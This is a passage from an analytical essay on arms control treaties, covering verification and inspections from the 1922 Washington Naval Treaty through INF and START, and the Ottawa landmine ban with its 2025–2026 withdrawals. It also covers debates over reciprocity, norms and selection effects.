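If the watcher's own intelligence falls below the threshold, the builder can raise the chance of detection by admitting inspectors. But the watcher may then learn so much about the builder's defences that it would do better to attack, or to arm to exploit the weaknesses it has found, than to keep the deal. The builder can also expel the inspectors and start arming openly. An agreement has to be worth more to the two states together than the combined value of these alternatives.

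The builder can safely grant only a limited amount of access, and the other state needs a minimum amount to catch cheating. If that minimum is below the builder's limit, any level of access between the two will support a deal. If it is above the limit, no inspection scheme can satisfy both states, even though both would gain from disarming.

In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing of military value, however strong the temptation to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave neither side weaker than it was without the deal, and both would save the cost of the arms race. But this result depends on the generous assumptions that inspections cost nothing, each state knows what the other stands to gain or lose, and punishment immediately follows detection. The model also covers only two states, so it is of little use for understanding a third country that never joined.

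Governments recognised the problem. A 1951 CIA study concluded that thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. In 1984 the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies opposed a Pentagon plan to open all government facilities to chemical weapons inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, Washington sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted on its own territory, confident that Moscow would refuse them. The common view that America was open and the Soviet Union secretive is therefore partly misleading.

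### Battleships

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on Iraq after 1991, on the great powers between the world wars and on the Cold War. Their main example of a deal without inspectors is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States, capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns above eight inches. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also halted most construction of new capital ships for ten years and required the American, British and Japanese navies to scrap some they had already built or begun.

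Governments could check these limits through spies and newspapers. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one, as did American and French officials. Small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, but the Admiralty considered them unimportant. Coe and Vaynman say that the treaty had no cooperative monitoring, which is slightly too strong. The treaty required each government to tell the others when it laid the keel of a replacement ship and what the ship's dimensions were, and they count such reports as a form of openness in their own model. But the treaty provided no inspectors to confirm the reports.

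The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories could switch from civil to military aircraft, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly, so espionage was not enough to verify limits. Inspections could have worked, as the Allies had shown in defeated Germany. Britain refused them, partly because inspectors would have seen how depleted its stocks of war material were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines. This comparison is strong evidence for the model, since the governments and the period were the same and the main difference was how easily outsiders could count the weapons.

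Ease of counting does not explain why Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the United States. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, recounts that President Harding planned to threaten an arms race if polite persuasion failed, and that American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables. This fits the leadership view. But to get Japan to agree to the ratio, the United States and Britain had to accept a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, which made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan. All five signatories had to ratify the treaty before it took effect, so American consent had no special legal weight.

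According to Dingman, governments scrapped their ships exactly as the treaty directed for the first five years. Competition shifted to cruisers, which the treaty restricted in size but not in number, until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited them too. Japan then gave notice that it was leaving, and its ambassador explained in a note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, that it wanted to end the system of ratios. Notice from any one party ended the treaty for all five, so it lapsed on 31 December 1936. The American Secretary of State, Hull (1934), expressed regret in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, but acknowledged that any nation may decline to renew a treaty.

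Better monitoring would not have prevented this, because Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. Dingman traces the decision to a struggle inside the Japanese navy, where opponents of the limits pushed supporters out of influential posts after 1930. Governments had also wanted to cut spending in the 1920s, but had since come to see warship building as a way out of the Depression. In the model's terms, the surplus S had shrunk. The model can describe such a change but cannot predict it, and Coe and Vaynman themselves attribute the collapse to political changes in Japan and Germany.

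### Nuclear tests

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also known as the Partial Test Ban, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other states could detect from a distance. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. Washington and Moscow agreed in principle to some inspections of suspicious sites, but Soviet officials regarded compulsory inspections as spying and would not allow as many as the United States wanted. The two governments therefore left underground testing legal, provided that no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders, as *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains. As the model predicts, the ban covered only tests that each side could monitor on its own, without inspectors.

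The Limited Test Ban Treaty has no inspection body. Under Article III of the text kept by the National Archives, only its three depositary governments had to ratify it for it to take effect. It did so on 10 October 1963, about two months after it was signed.

France and China never signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and both tested in the atmosphere after it took effect. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and held its last atmospheric test in October 1980. France began testing in the Algerian Sahara in 1960 and conducted atmospheric tests in the South Pacific from 1966 to 1974. Both were building new arsenals and had little reason to stop because two much larger nuclear powers had moved their tests underground. The superpowers kept to the treaty anyway, probably because the French and Chinese programmes were too small to upset the balance between them.

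Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests. While the case was pending, the Court told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on their territory. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and held further tests in 1973 and 1974. French leaders announced publicly that the 1974 series would be their last in the atmosphere. In December 1974 the Court decided, by nine votes to six, that these statements legally bound France and that the case no longer had any purpose. It never ruled on whether atmospheric testing was illegal.

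France thus acquired a legal duty to stop atmospheric testing without joining the treaty or receiving a promise from anyone, which reciprocity cannot explain. Protests from Pacific countries and France's new ability to test underground are better explanations. Mutual checking kept the United States and the Soviet Union complying with the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but American membership did not restrain states outside the treaty.

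### Satellites, SALT I and the ABM Treaty

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' stocks of missiles, bombers and missile defences, and verifying the freeze with inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials privately decided that letting Soviet inspectors into American production plants would not be in the national interest either, and that without plant visits they could not check Soviet compliance. Yet in May 1972 the two governments signed two agreements that included no inspections, the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I.

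Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. Each side could use them to count missile silos and submarines but could not reliably count the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers. The Interim Agreement froze land-based launchers for long-range missiles for five years, at about 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and set separate ceilings for submarines. Each side would verify compliance with its own satellites and other monitoring systems, known as national technical means. Both agreements forbade interfering with the other side's systems or deliberately hiding weapons from them, although the two rivals had previously treated spying from space as a threat.

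The comparison with 1964 is less clear-cut than the one between warships and aircraft. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so only their quality and coverage changed. The military balance also changed. Coe and Vaynman note in their appendix that the proposed freeze would have locked in a Soviet disadvantage, which gave Moscow a reason to refuse it however it was verified. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based launchers than the United States. Satellites made it possible to check an agreement, but Soviet leaders probably also needed to catch up before they would accept a freeze.

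The Interim Agreement also left a large gap because it limited launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. Both sides went on fitting several warheads to each missile. Competition moved to what the agreement did not cover, much as it had moved from battleships to cruisers in the 1920s.

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, because a country with a nationwide shield might hope to survive retaliation and so be readier to strike first. It allowed each side two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptor missiles each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, since one deep inland could help guide interceptors in a nationwide defence.

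In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration called it a violation, and in 1988 said it could not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar remained. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar and admitted the next month that it violated the treaty.

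National technical means worked well at Krasnoyarsk, although a building of that size was easy for a satellite to spot. The American response fits the model less well, because in the model the watcher ends the deal when it detects cheating. The United States instead stayed in the treaty, complained for six years and made further agreements depend on a remedy. It succeeded only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and wanted those agreements. Washington's threat had force because Moscow valued American restraint, which supports the reciprocity view, but reciprocity worked through slow bargaining rather than an immediate return to arms racing.

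### Inspectors at the missile factories

Satellites could not verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles because the Soviet SS-20's mobile launcher could move at night and was easy to conceal. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of any facility connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused, believing that inspectors would use the inspections to study its other weapons. When an agreement began to look possible, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth aircraft and radar. Critics in Washington called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it could have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA suggested giving up inspections altogether.

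One Soviet factory was hard to monitor because it made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the longer-range SS-25, which it would not. The two missiles had identical first stages. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage inside its closed canister, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart without opening the canister and seeing how the permitted missile worked. The scanner raised the chance of detecting cheating while revealing very little else, which brought a deal within both limits of the model.

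The INF Treaty of December 1987 eliminated land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspectors checked the initial declarations, watched the destruction and confirmed that bases had closed. They also monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country around the clock. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

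Politics did more than the scanner to change the Soviet position on inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspections in Europe would expose the disorganisation of Soviet divisions and let foreigners "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. Shevardnadze later wrote that resistance to inspections had mostly been an effort to hide weaknesses and failings. Coe and Vaynman interpret the change as a new judgement that inspections would do little military harm. But inspections could also strengthen Gorbachev's control over the military, and at one point his government proposed more intrusive ones than Washington would accept. A leader who wants an agreement for other reasons may well conclude that its risks are small. The perceived danger of inspections and the desire for a treaty changed together,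 so the case is weaker evidence for the model than it first appears.

START I, which the two presidents signed in July 1991, applied the same methods to long-range weapons. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. Each side checked the other through satellites, exchanges of data, twelve types of on-site inspection and continuous monitoring at missile plants. They also agreed to share the radio data that missiles transmit during flight tests. After the Soviet Union broke up, some of its long-range weapons remained in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, so the treaty could not take effect until those three states had ratified it along with the United States and Russia. All three were far weaker than the United States, but they had to ratify for the same reason it did, which was that they had weapons covered by the treaty.

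### Political upheaval

Coe and Vaynman's model treats the benefits and dangers as fixed, so it does not predict when rivals will reach an agreement. To explain the timing, Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval, such as a new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest, creates openings for arms control by making a government less sure of what its rival wants. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

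The argument is that upheaval can lead to an agreement in two ways, depending on what the observing state believed beforehand. A state that trusted its rival may have relied on an informal understanding. Upheaval makes it less confident, so it hedges by asking for a written agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. A state that expected its rival to cheat would have seen no point in an agreement. Upheaval makes cheating seem less certain, so it may risk a deal, but only with intrusive inspections. In both cases, the state has become less sure of what its rival will do. A government that was 90 percent sure its rival would cheat might now put the chance closer to 50 percent, without having to believe that the rival has become friendly.

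Vaynman's opening example is a meeting in a Miami hotel in September 1987, where Reagan's advisers argued over how much inspection the INF Treaty needed and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman acknowledges that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce, so the Soviet half of the example depends partly on inference. It is also hard to separate the effect of American uncertainty about Gorbachev from the effect of his policy. Washington may have accepted the treaty because he offered terms that his predecessors had refused, not because it was unsure about him.

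The theory helps explain why talks that broke down in 1983 produced a treaty with inspections four years later. It also covers rivalries in which American weapons are not at issue, since Vaynman's cases include India and Pakistan as well as Israel and Egypt. But Vaynman's argument concerns how agreements begin, and a change of government that makes a new treaty possible may also put an old one at risk. Japan's political turmoil in the early 1930s brought to power the officers who ended the Washington Naval Treaty.

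### Seeking an advantage

The reciprocity view treats a treaty as a bargain that saves both sides money or reduces their danger. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argued that states also use arms control to gain an advantage, by limiting what a rival does well or by delaying competition until they are better placed to win it. The naval treaty of 1922 gave the United States more battleships than Japan and gave Japan a stronger position in its own region, so both could regard it as a gain in their rivalry.

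Maurer's main evidence is the American side of the ABM negotiations. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would eventually produce a much better missile defence than anything the Soviet Union could build, and they wanted twelve sites. But in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and the Vice President broke the tie to save it. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would fund only two sites, so they supported a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level. When Congress later seemed willing to fund more, the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. Moscow insisted on equal numbers, and Nixon gave way.

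This history partly supports the reciprocity view, since the Soviet Union could and did refuse unequal terms. In a brief reply to Maurer, Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, and that competitive motives therefore cannot explain why agreements are rare. Their model can also accommodate an unequal bargain, because it depends only on whether a deal produces a surplus, not on who gets most of it.

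Their answer explains why states sign treaties better than it explains why treaties last. Someone who believes that time is on their side will value a treaty less each year, and the model leaves out such expectations by holding each state's prospects constant. Laird, Packard and their allies planned for change by making sure that the ABM Treaty permitted research and some testing. They also obtained a "supreme interests" withdrawal clause, over objections from Soviet negotiators and from American officials who wanted a permanent limit. The United States used that clause to leave in 2002.

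## The case that treaties can bind without the United States

American withdrawal ended the ABM Treaty because the treaty restrained only the United States and one rival. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty (the Ottawa Convention) has never included the United States, Russia or China, yet 162 countries belong to it and nearly all of them report having no anti-personnel mines in stock. American leadership does not explain this well, since the United States did not recruit the members, and neither does reciprocity between rivals, since some members gave up the mines while a hostile neighbour kept them.

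In *Norm development without the great powers* (2012), the political scientist Adam Bower argued that the members of a treaty can build a "community of obligation" without help from powerful states. They come to treat the rule as ordinary good conduct, and their expectations put pressure on governments that refused to join. Bower therefore thinks the founders of the landmine ban made a sound choice in preferring a strict treaty without some important states to a weak one that the great powers would accept.

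In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, a 2015 article, Bower explains that a new treaty can put pressure on states outside it because it joins a body of older rules that nearly every state already accepts. The laws of war, for example, require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but an anti-personnel mine explodes under whoever steps on it, sometimes decades after the fighting ends. Once campaigners have made this the main argument against mines, a government can't dismiss the ban just by pointing out that it never signed. It has to explain how its own mines respect the older rule, and the explanation may commit it to new limits.

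Bower disputes two common assumptions: that members obey a treaty only when leading states enforce it, and that great powers ignore rules they dislike. Non-members' behaviour is hard to interpret, since an army may leave its mines in storage because it is at peace or has better weapons, so Bower studies how governments justify their actions as well as what they do. The theory would be doubtful if members abandoned the mine ban once it became burdensome, or if non-members changed only their language.

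### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is an older treaty that took effect without American ratification. At a conference on the arms trade, American delegates had proposed a ban on poison gas, and the United States signed the resulting protocol. But the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the chemical industry campaigned against it, and the Senate dropped it in 1926 without a vote. The protocol entered into force in 1928. By 1930 France, Italy, the Soviet Union, Germany and Britain had all joined. Japan, like the United States, had signed but not ratified.

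The protocol bans only the use of gas and germ weapons, so states could still make and store them. It provides no inspectors or penalties. Many members joined with reservations, like the later American one, that left them free to reply in kind.

Gas caused around a million casualties in the First World War. In the Second, the main European armies had large stocks of it but hardly ever used it against each other. The most obvious reason is fear of retaliation. President Roosevelt announced in June 1943 that the United States would use gas only if its enemies did so first, and would then retaliate in full. Germany had developed tabun, a nerve agent unknown to the Allies, but Hitler's advisers told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably had it too. When Churchill asked in July 1944 about attacking Germany with gas, his military planners advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate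 against British cities.

The exceptions also support the retaliation explanation. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties to the protocol. Japan used gas many times in China from 1937 and spread plague and other diseases there. Neither Ethiopia nor China could reply in kind. Japanese forces had the same weapons and the same legal position when they fought the Americans, who could reply, and they used almost no gas against them. (Nazi Germany killed more than a million people in gas chambers, but this was the murder of captives and not a method of fighting.)

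Fear of retaliation does not fully explain why gas went unused. By early 1945 Japan could do little to answer a gas attack, and American planners considered gassing the dug-in garrison of Iwo Jima. Roosevelt reportedly refused, and nearly 7,000 Americans died taking the island. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro pointed to a military culture in which most officers disliked gas, so their armies had neither trained nor equipped themselves to fight with it, and generals seldom asked for it. Richard Price, another political scientist, traced a longer history of stigma, to which the protocol contributed by treating gas as a separate and disreputable kind of weapon.

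The evidence favors retaliation over stigma as the explanation, because the use of gas matched the victim's ability to respond much more closely than it matched membership of the protocol. The stigma probably mattered most before the war, when it discouraged armies from preparing for gas and made non-use the default. The United States was important to this restraint even though it was outside the treaty, because its stockpile helped deter Germany and Japan, and its ratification would have added little.

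American policy moved towards the protocol long before the Senate did. In 1969 President Nixon renounced the first use of lethal chemical weapons and gave up biological weapons entirely. The following year he sent the protocol back to the Senate, where it stalled over whether it covered the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. The UN General Assembly had voted in December 1969 that it did, by 80 to 3, with the United States opposed. The Senate consented in December 1974, after President Ford agreed to renounce most first use of tear gas and herbicides in war, and the United States ratified in 1975. This sequence fits Bower's theory quite well, since the United States defended a narrow reading of the treaty from outside it, gave up most of the disputed practice and finally joined, although the process took half a century.

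### How the mine ban bypassed Washington

Governments first tried to deal with landmines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. Its members met in 1995 and 1996 to strengthen its existing protocol on mines. They worked by consensus, so any of them could block a ban, and they agreed instead on a set of restrictions called the Amended Mines Protocol. It requires armies, for instance, to record minefields and to fit mines scattered from aircraft or artillery with devices that destroy or disable them after a time. The United States, Russia and China could all accept these restrictions.

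In October 1996, Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria drafted a text, and a group of mostly small and medium-sized states led the talks, working closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, quotes Axworthy as crediting these organisations with much of the momentum. Campaigners have since proposed negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way.

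The United States preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, which also worked by consensus, and joined the Ottawa talks only in August 1997. The final negotiations opened in Oslo the next month under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so the United States could not block the text alone. It offered to sign if the other countries accepted a package of changes.

One was an exception for Korea, where American commanders relied on mines to slow any North Korean attack on Seoul. Another concerned "mixed" systems, which scatter anti-tank mines together with anti-personnel mines that stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines by hand. The treaty permits anti-tank mines and devices attached to them that explode when someone tampers with the mine. American negotiators wanted the separate anti-personnel mines in mixed systems to count as such devices. The United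 States also asked for a right to withdraw when its supreme interests were at stake, and for either a nine-year delay in applying parts of the treaty or stricter terms for entry into force, requiring ratification by 60 countries, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

The entry-into-force condition would have given the United States, Russia and China a veto each, as the nuclear test ban had a year earlier. The other delegations refused the package, and President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997.

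The treaty was to take effect about six months after the fortieth ratification, no matter which states ratified. Burkina Faso was the fortieth state to ratify, in September 1998, and the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999. Members promise never to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten, with possible extensions, to clear their minefields. Article 19 forbids reservations, so no member could join and keep an exception like the one the United States wanted for Korea.

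American critics objected to the procedure as well as the text. Groves and Bromund (2010), in *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that a ban would weaken the defence of South Korea and that the way states made the treaty undermined responsible diplomacy. They have a point about the drawbacks of excluding major military powers, since the armies with the largest stocks of mines stayed outside the treaty. But states had already tried negotiating in the consensus forum, where they agreed only to restrictions.

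### What members did

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) summarises the latest edition of Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual report. Ninety-four members have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, and 157 of the 162 say they hold none. Thirty-two have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Oman in 2025 and Croatia in 2026. Greece and Ukraine still have mines they should have destroyed years ago. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign and contributes to the Monitor, so it is not a neutral judge of the treaty, but it reports these failures as well as the successes.

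Production fell too. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and in 2020 Amnesty International USA counted 41 that had stopped. The Monitor now lists 15 countries that make them or keep the option to, including five that are probably active: India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea.

At first, the use of antipersonnel mines also fell among governments outside the Mine Ban Treaty. Landmine Monitor's early editions confirmed use by 17 governments between 1997 and 1999, nearly all of them outside the treaty at the time. Its 2010 edition could confirm new use by only one government, Myanmar's, although wars had not become rare in the meantime. Opponents of the treaty also changed their public positions. India and China declared that they favoured eliminating the weapon eventually, and no country voted against the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty in its first decade.

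Casualty figures are less useful for judging the treaty. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The Monitor's totals had fallen from 7,093 in 2020 to about 4,700 in 2022 before rising again. But they include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, and from mines that armies laid long ago or that rebel groups improvised. Myanmar, with 1,891 casualties, and Syria, with 1,602, had the most in 2025, and neither belongs to the treaty. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that the number in Syria rose by more than half, largely because refugees were returning to contaminated land. Casualties can therefore rise while the political situation improves, so a higher total is weak evidence of whether members obey the treaty.

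The treaty also benefited from American money. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes the United States as the world's leading funder of mine clearance, even though it never joined the treaty. A freeze on American foreign aid disrupted programmes in 2025, but The National reports that total funding for clearance held steady that year. Members could thus set the rule and destroy their own stocks without the United States, but mine clearance in poor countries depended partly on American funding.

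### American policy from 1992 to 2026

Bower's boldest claim, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, is that the ban changed American policy. He argues that campaigners and sympathetic politicians drew American officials into a long debate about the harm mines do to civilians. To deflect criticism, each administration accepted a little more of the campaigners' case without accepting the treaty. Officials who had conceded that mines were a humanitarian problem then had to look for alternatives and adjust military doctrine and purchasing, which left later officials with fewer choices. Bower calls this rhetorical entrapment and says it led to the "effective abandonment" of the weapon.

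The record up to 2014 supports him. Congress halted exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, and in 1994 Clinton became the first national leader to call at the United Nations for their eventual elimination. The United States stopped producing them in 1997. According to Amnesty International USA, it used none after the Gulf War of 1991 apart from a single munition in 2002, despite long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. In 2004 the Bush administration ruled out joining the treaty but promised to give up "persistent" mines, which do not destroy or disable themselves. President Obama went further in September 2014. According to *Hagel Supports Changes to U.S. Policy on Landmines* (2014), outside the Korean Peninsula the Defense Department would no longer use anti-personnel mines or help others break the Ottawa rules, and it would begin destroying mines it did not need for South Korea.

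However, the export ban poses a difficulty for Bower because it preceded the treaty by five years and began in the same year that activists founded the international campaign. Its sponsor, Senator Patrick Leahy, was responding to veterans and other activists at home. American politicians helped create the standard that other governments later used against American policy. This does not refute Bower's account, which includes domestic politicians, but the United States contributed more to the landmine norm than the phrase "without the great powers" suggests.

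After 2014 the policy changed with the president. The first Trump administration cancelled Obama's limits in January 2020. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, commanders could then use non-persistent mines wherever they judged necessary. *US rolls back more permissive 2020 anti-personnel landmine policy* (Roque, 2022) reported that President Biden restored the Korea-only rule in June 2022. In November and December 2024 his administration announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, calling this a limited exception. Ukraine belongs to the treaty, which forbids its members to acquire such mines, so the United States, which does not belong, was helping a member break its obligations.

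In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the policy again. His memorandum, issued by the Department of War (2025), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, removed all geographic limits, let regional commanders authorise the use of mines and stopped the destruction of usable stocks. It also ordered a review to produce a permanent policy within 90 days, with interim rules until then. There is some evidence of renewed use. Landmine Monitor reported that American forces may have dropped anti-vehicle mines from the Gator system in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, but Gator normally scatters anti-personnel mines alongside them and is one of the mixed systems that Washington tried to protect in 1997.

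Entrapment implies that officials will find it hard to retreat from their concessions, but the reversals of 2020 and 2025 took only a change of president and a memorandum. "Effective abandonment" accurately described American policy in 2014, but the policy did not last. Part of Bower's argument survives. The Hegseth memorandum still excludes persistent mines, requires every mine to destroy itself within 30 days of being laid, and defends the new rules as limiting harm to civilians, none of which an American official would have felt obliged to write in 1980.

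Yet these limits follow the Amended Mines Protocol, which the United States accepted as law, and in places go beyond it. They do not meet the terms of the Ottawa treaty, which also bans self-destructing mines. By agreeing that long-lasting mines were the problem, American officials could answer the humanitarian argument and still keep the weapon. The campaign changed which mines the United States is willing to use and how it justifies them, but did not commit the country to giving them up.

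### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

A more serious problem for the theory is that members have begun to leave. Ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). The withdrawals, the first in the treaty's history, each took effect six months later, on 27 December 2025, 10 January 2026 and 20 February 2026.

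All five cited Russia. Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes their shared reason, the "security situation in our region". In an interview carried by The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*, Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, told the Associated Press that mines were among the most important parts of the defences his country was building along its borders with Russia and Belarus. He noted that Russia had never accepted the ban, and said Poland would lay mines only if it faced a realistic threat of attack. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028.

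Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. Instead, on 18 July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during its war with Russia, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. Nothing in the treaty allows this. A speaker at UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) explained that the words "under any circumstances" plainly cover wartime and that the ban on reservations rules out exemptions that a state grants itself. The members rejected the suspension at their December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend. Ukraine has since made and used new anti-personnel mines, some dropped by drones. Human Rights Watch considers Ukraine still fully bound by the treaty and in violation of it.

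The other members' response was mild. Their final report expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals and called them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak, according to Abramson. If the community of obligation can penalize states that leave, the penalty has so far been small.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 explains the exits far better than American absence does. The United States had been outside the treaty since 1997, and all five countries joined anyway. Poland and Finland waited until 2012 because they worried about their eastern borders, then gave up their mines without any American commitment to do the same. The memorandum Hegseth signed cannot have prompted the withdrawals, because all five countries had given notice months earlier.

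The United States may still have had an indirect influence. In late 2024 it sent mines to Ukraine, which membership would have forbidden, and this made the weapon look more acceptable to its European allies. The ministers' joint recommendation came two months after President Trump returned to office, when European governments had begun to doubt American protection. Those doubts may have hastened the landmine decisions, but the movement away from these bans had already begun under Biden. Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the separate treaty banning cluster munitions, also because of Russia. The doubts also concerned the United States as an ally, and it could have caused them even if it had joined the treaty.

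Russia's absence mattered far more. The Mine Ban Treaty requires each member to give up mines whatever its neighbours do. This is easy for a country that expects no invasion, but one that expects an invasion gets nothing from its rival in return. The reciprocity view would predict trouble along Russia's border, but Bower's theory would not.

A threat from Russia does not by itself make a state leave, though. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, which its diplomats helped to create. Lebanon joined during a conflict. The five departing states waited the required six months before acquiring mines, and Poland and Finland, which had destroyed their stocks, have to rebuild an industry to replace them. Membership delayed rearmament and made it more expensive, but could not prevent it.

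### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Supporters of the mine ban used the same method twice more. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, and could enter into force once any 30 states ratified it. It did so in 2010 without the United States, Russia or China, and more than 100 states have joined. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first to leave. The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, but Ukraine had never joined the convention and so did not violate it by accepting them.

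The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted at the United Nations in 2017, needed 50 ratifications and took effect in January 2021. More than 70 states belong to it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it or reduced its arsenal because of it. The halt in nuclear test explosions, which most of those states have observed without a treaty in force, has restrained them more. Members of the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons of their own to destroy when they joined, unlike members of the mine ban, which gave up tens of millions of mines their armies had bought and planned to use.

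## The case that treaties bind very little with or without the United States

Sceptics think most arms control resembles the nuclear weapons ban, whose members gave up no weapons. They make two separate arguments. The selection argument is that governments sign treaties requiring what they already meant to do, so a good record of compliance proves little, and the United States would behave much the same without the treaties it joins. The exploitation argument is that open societies keep their promises while closed rivals cheat, so United States membership mainly restrains the United States itself.

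### Signing what was already planned

In a hypothetical group of ten states, six have no interest in a weapon and immediately sign a treaty banning it. The other four want the weapon, but one drops its plans and signs, while three stay out and arm. All seven members comply and all three non-members have the weapon, so the treaty looks completely effective, although it changed the behaviour of only one state. If that state had also stayed out and armed, the compliance rate would still have been 100 percent, even though the treaty would have changed no state's behaviour.

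*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) used the selection argument against what it called the managerial school. Scholars in this school, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, had observed that states generally keep their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes violations. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or social and economic change, and recommended consultation and technical help instead of penalties.

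Downs and colleagues compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts. She finds that orchestras whose rehearsals were cut by 75 percent play as accurately as the others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But those orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose how demanding their treaties are, so a fair test has to account for a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done.

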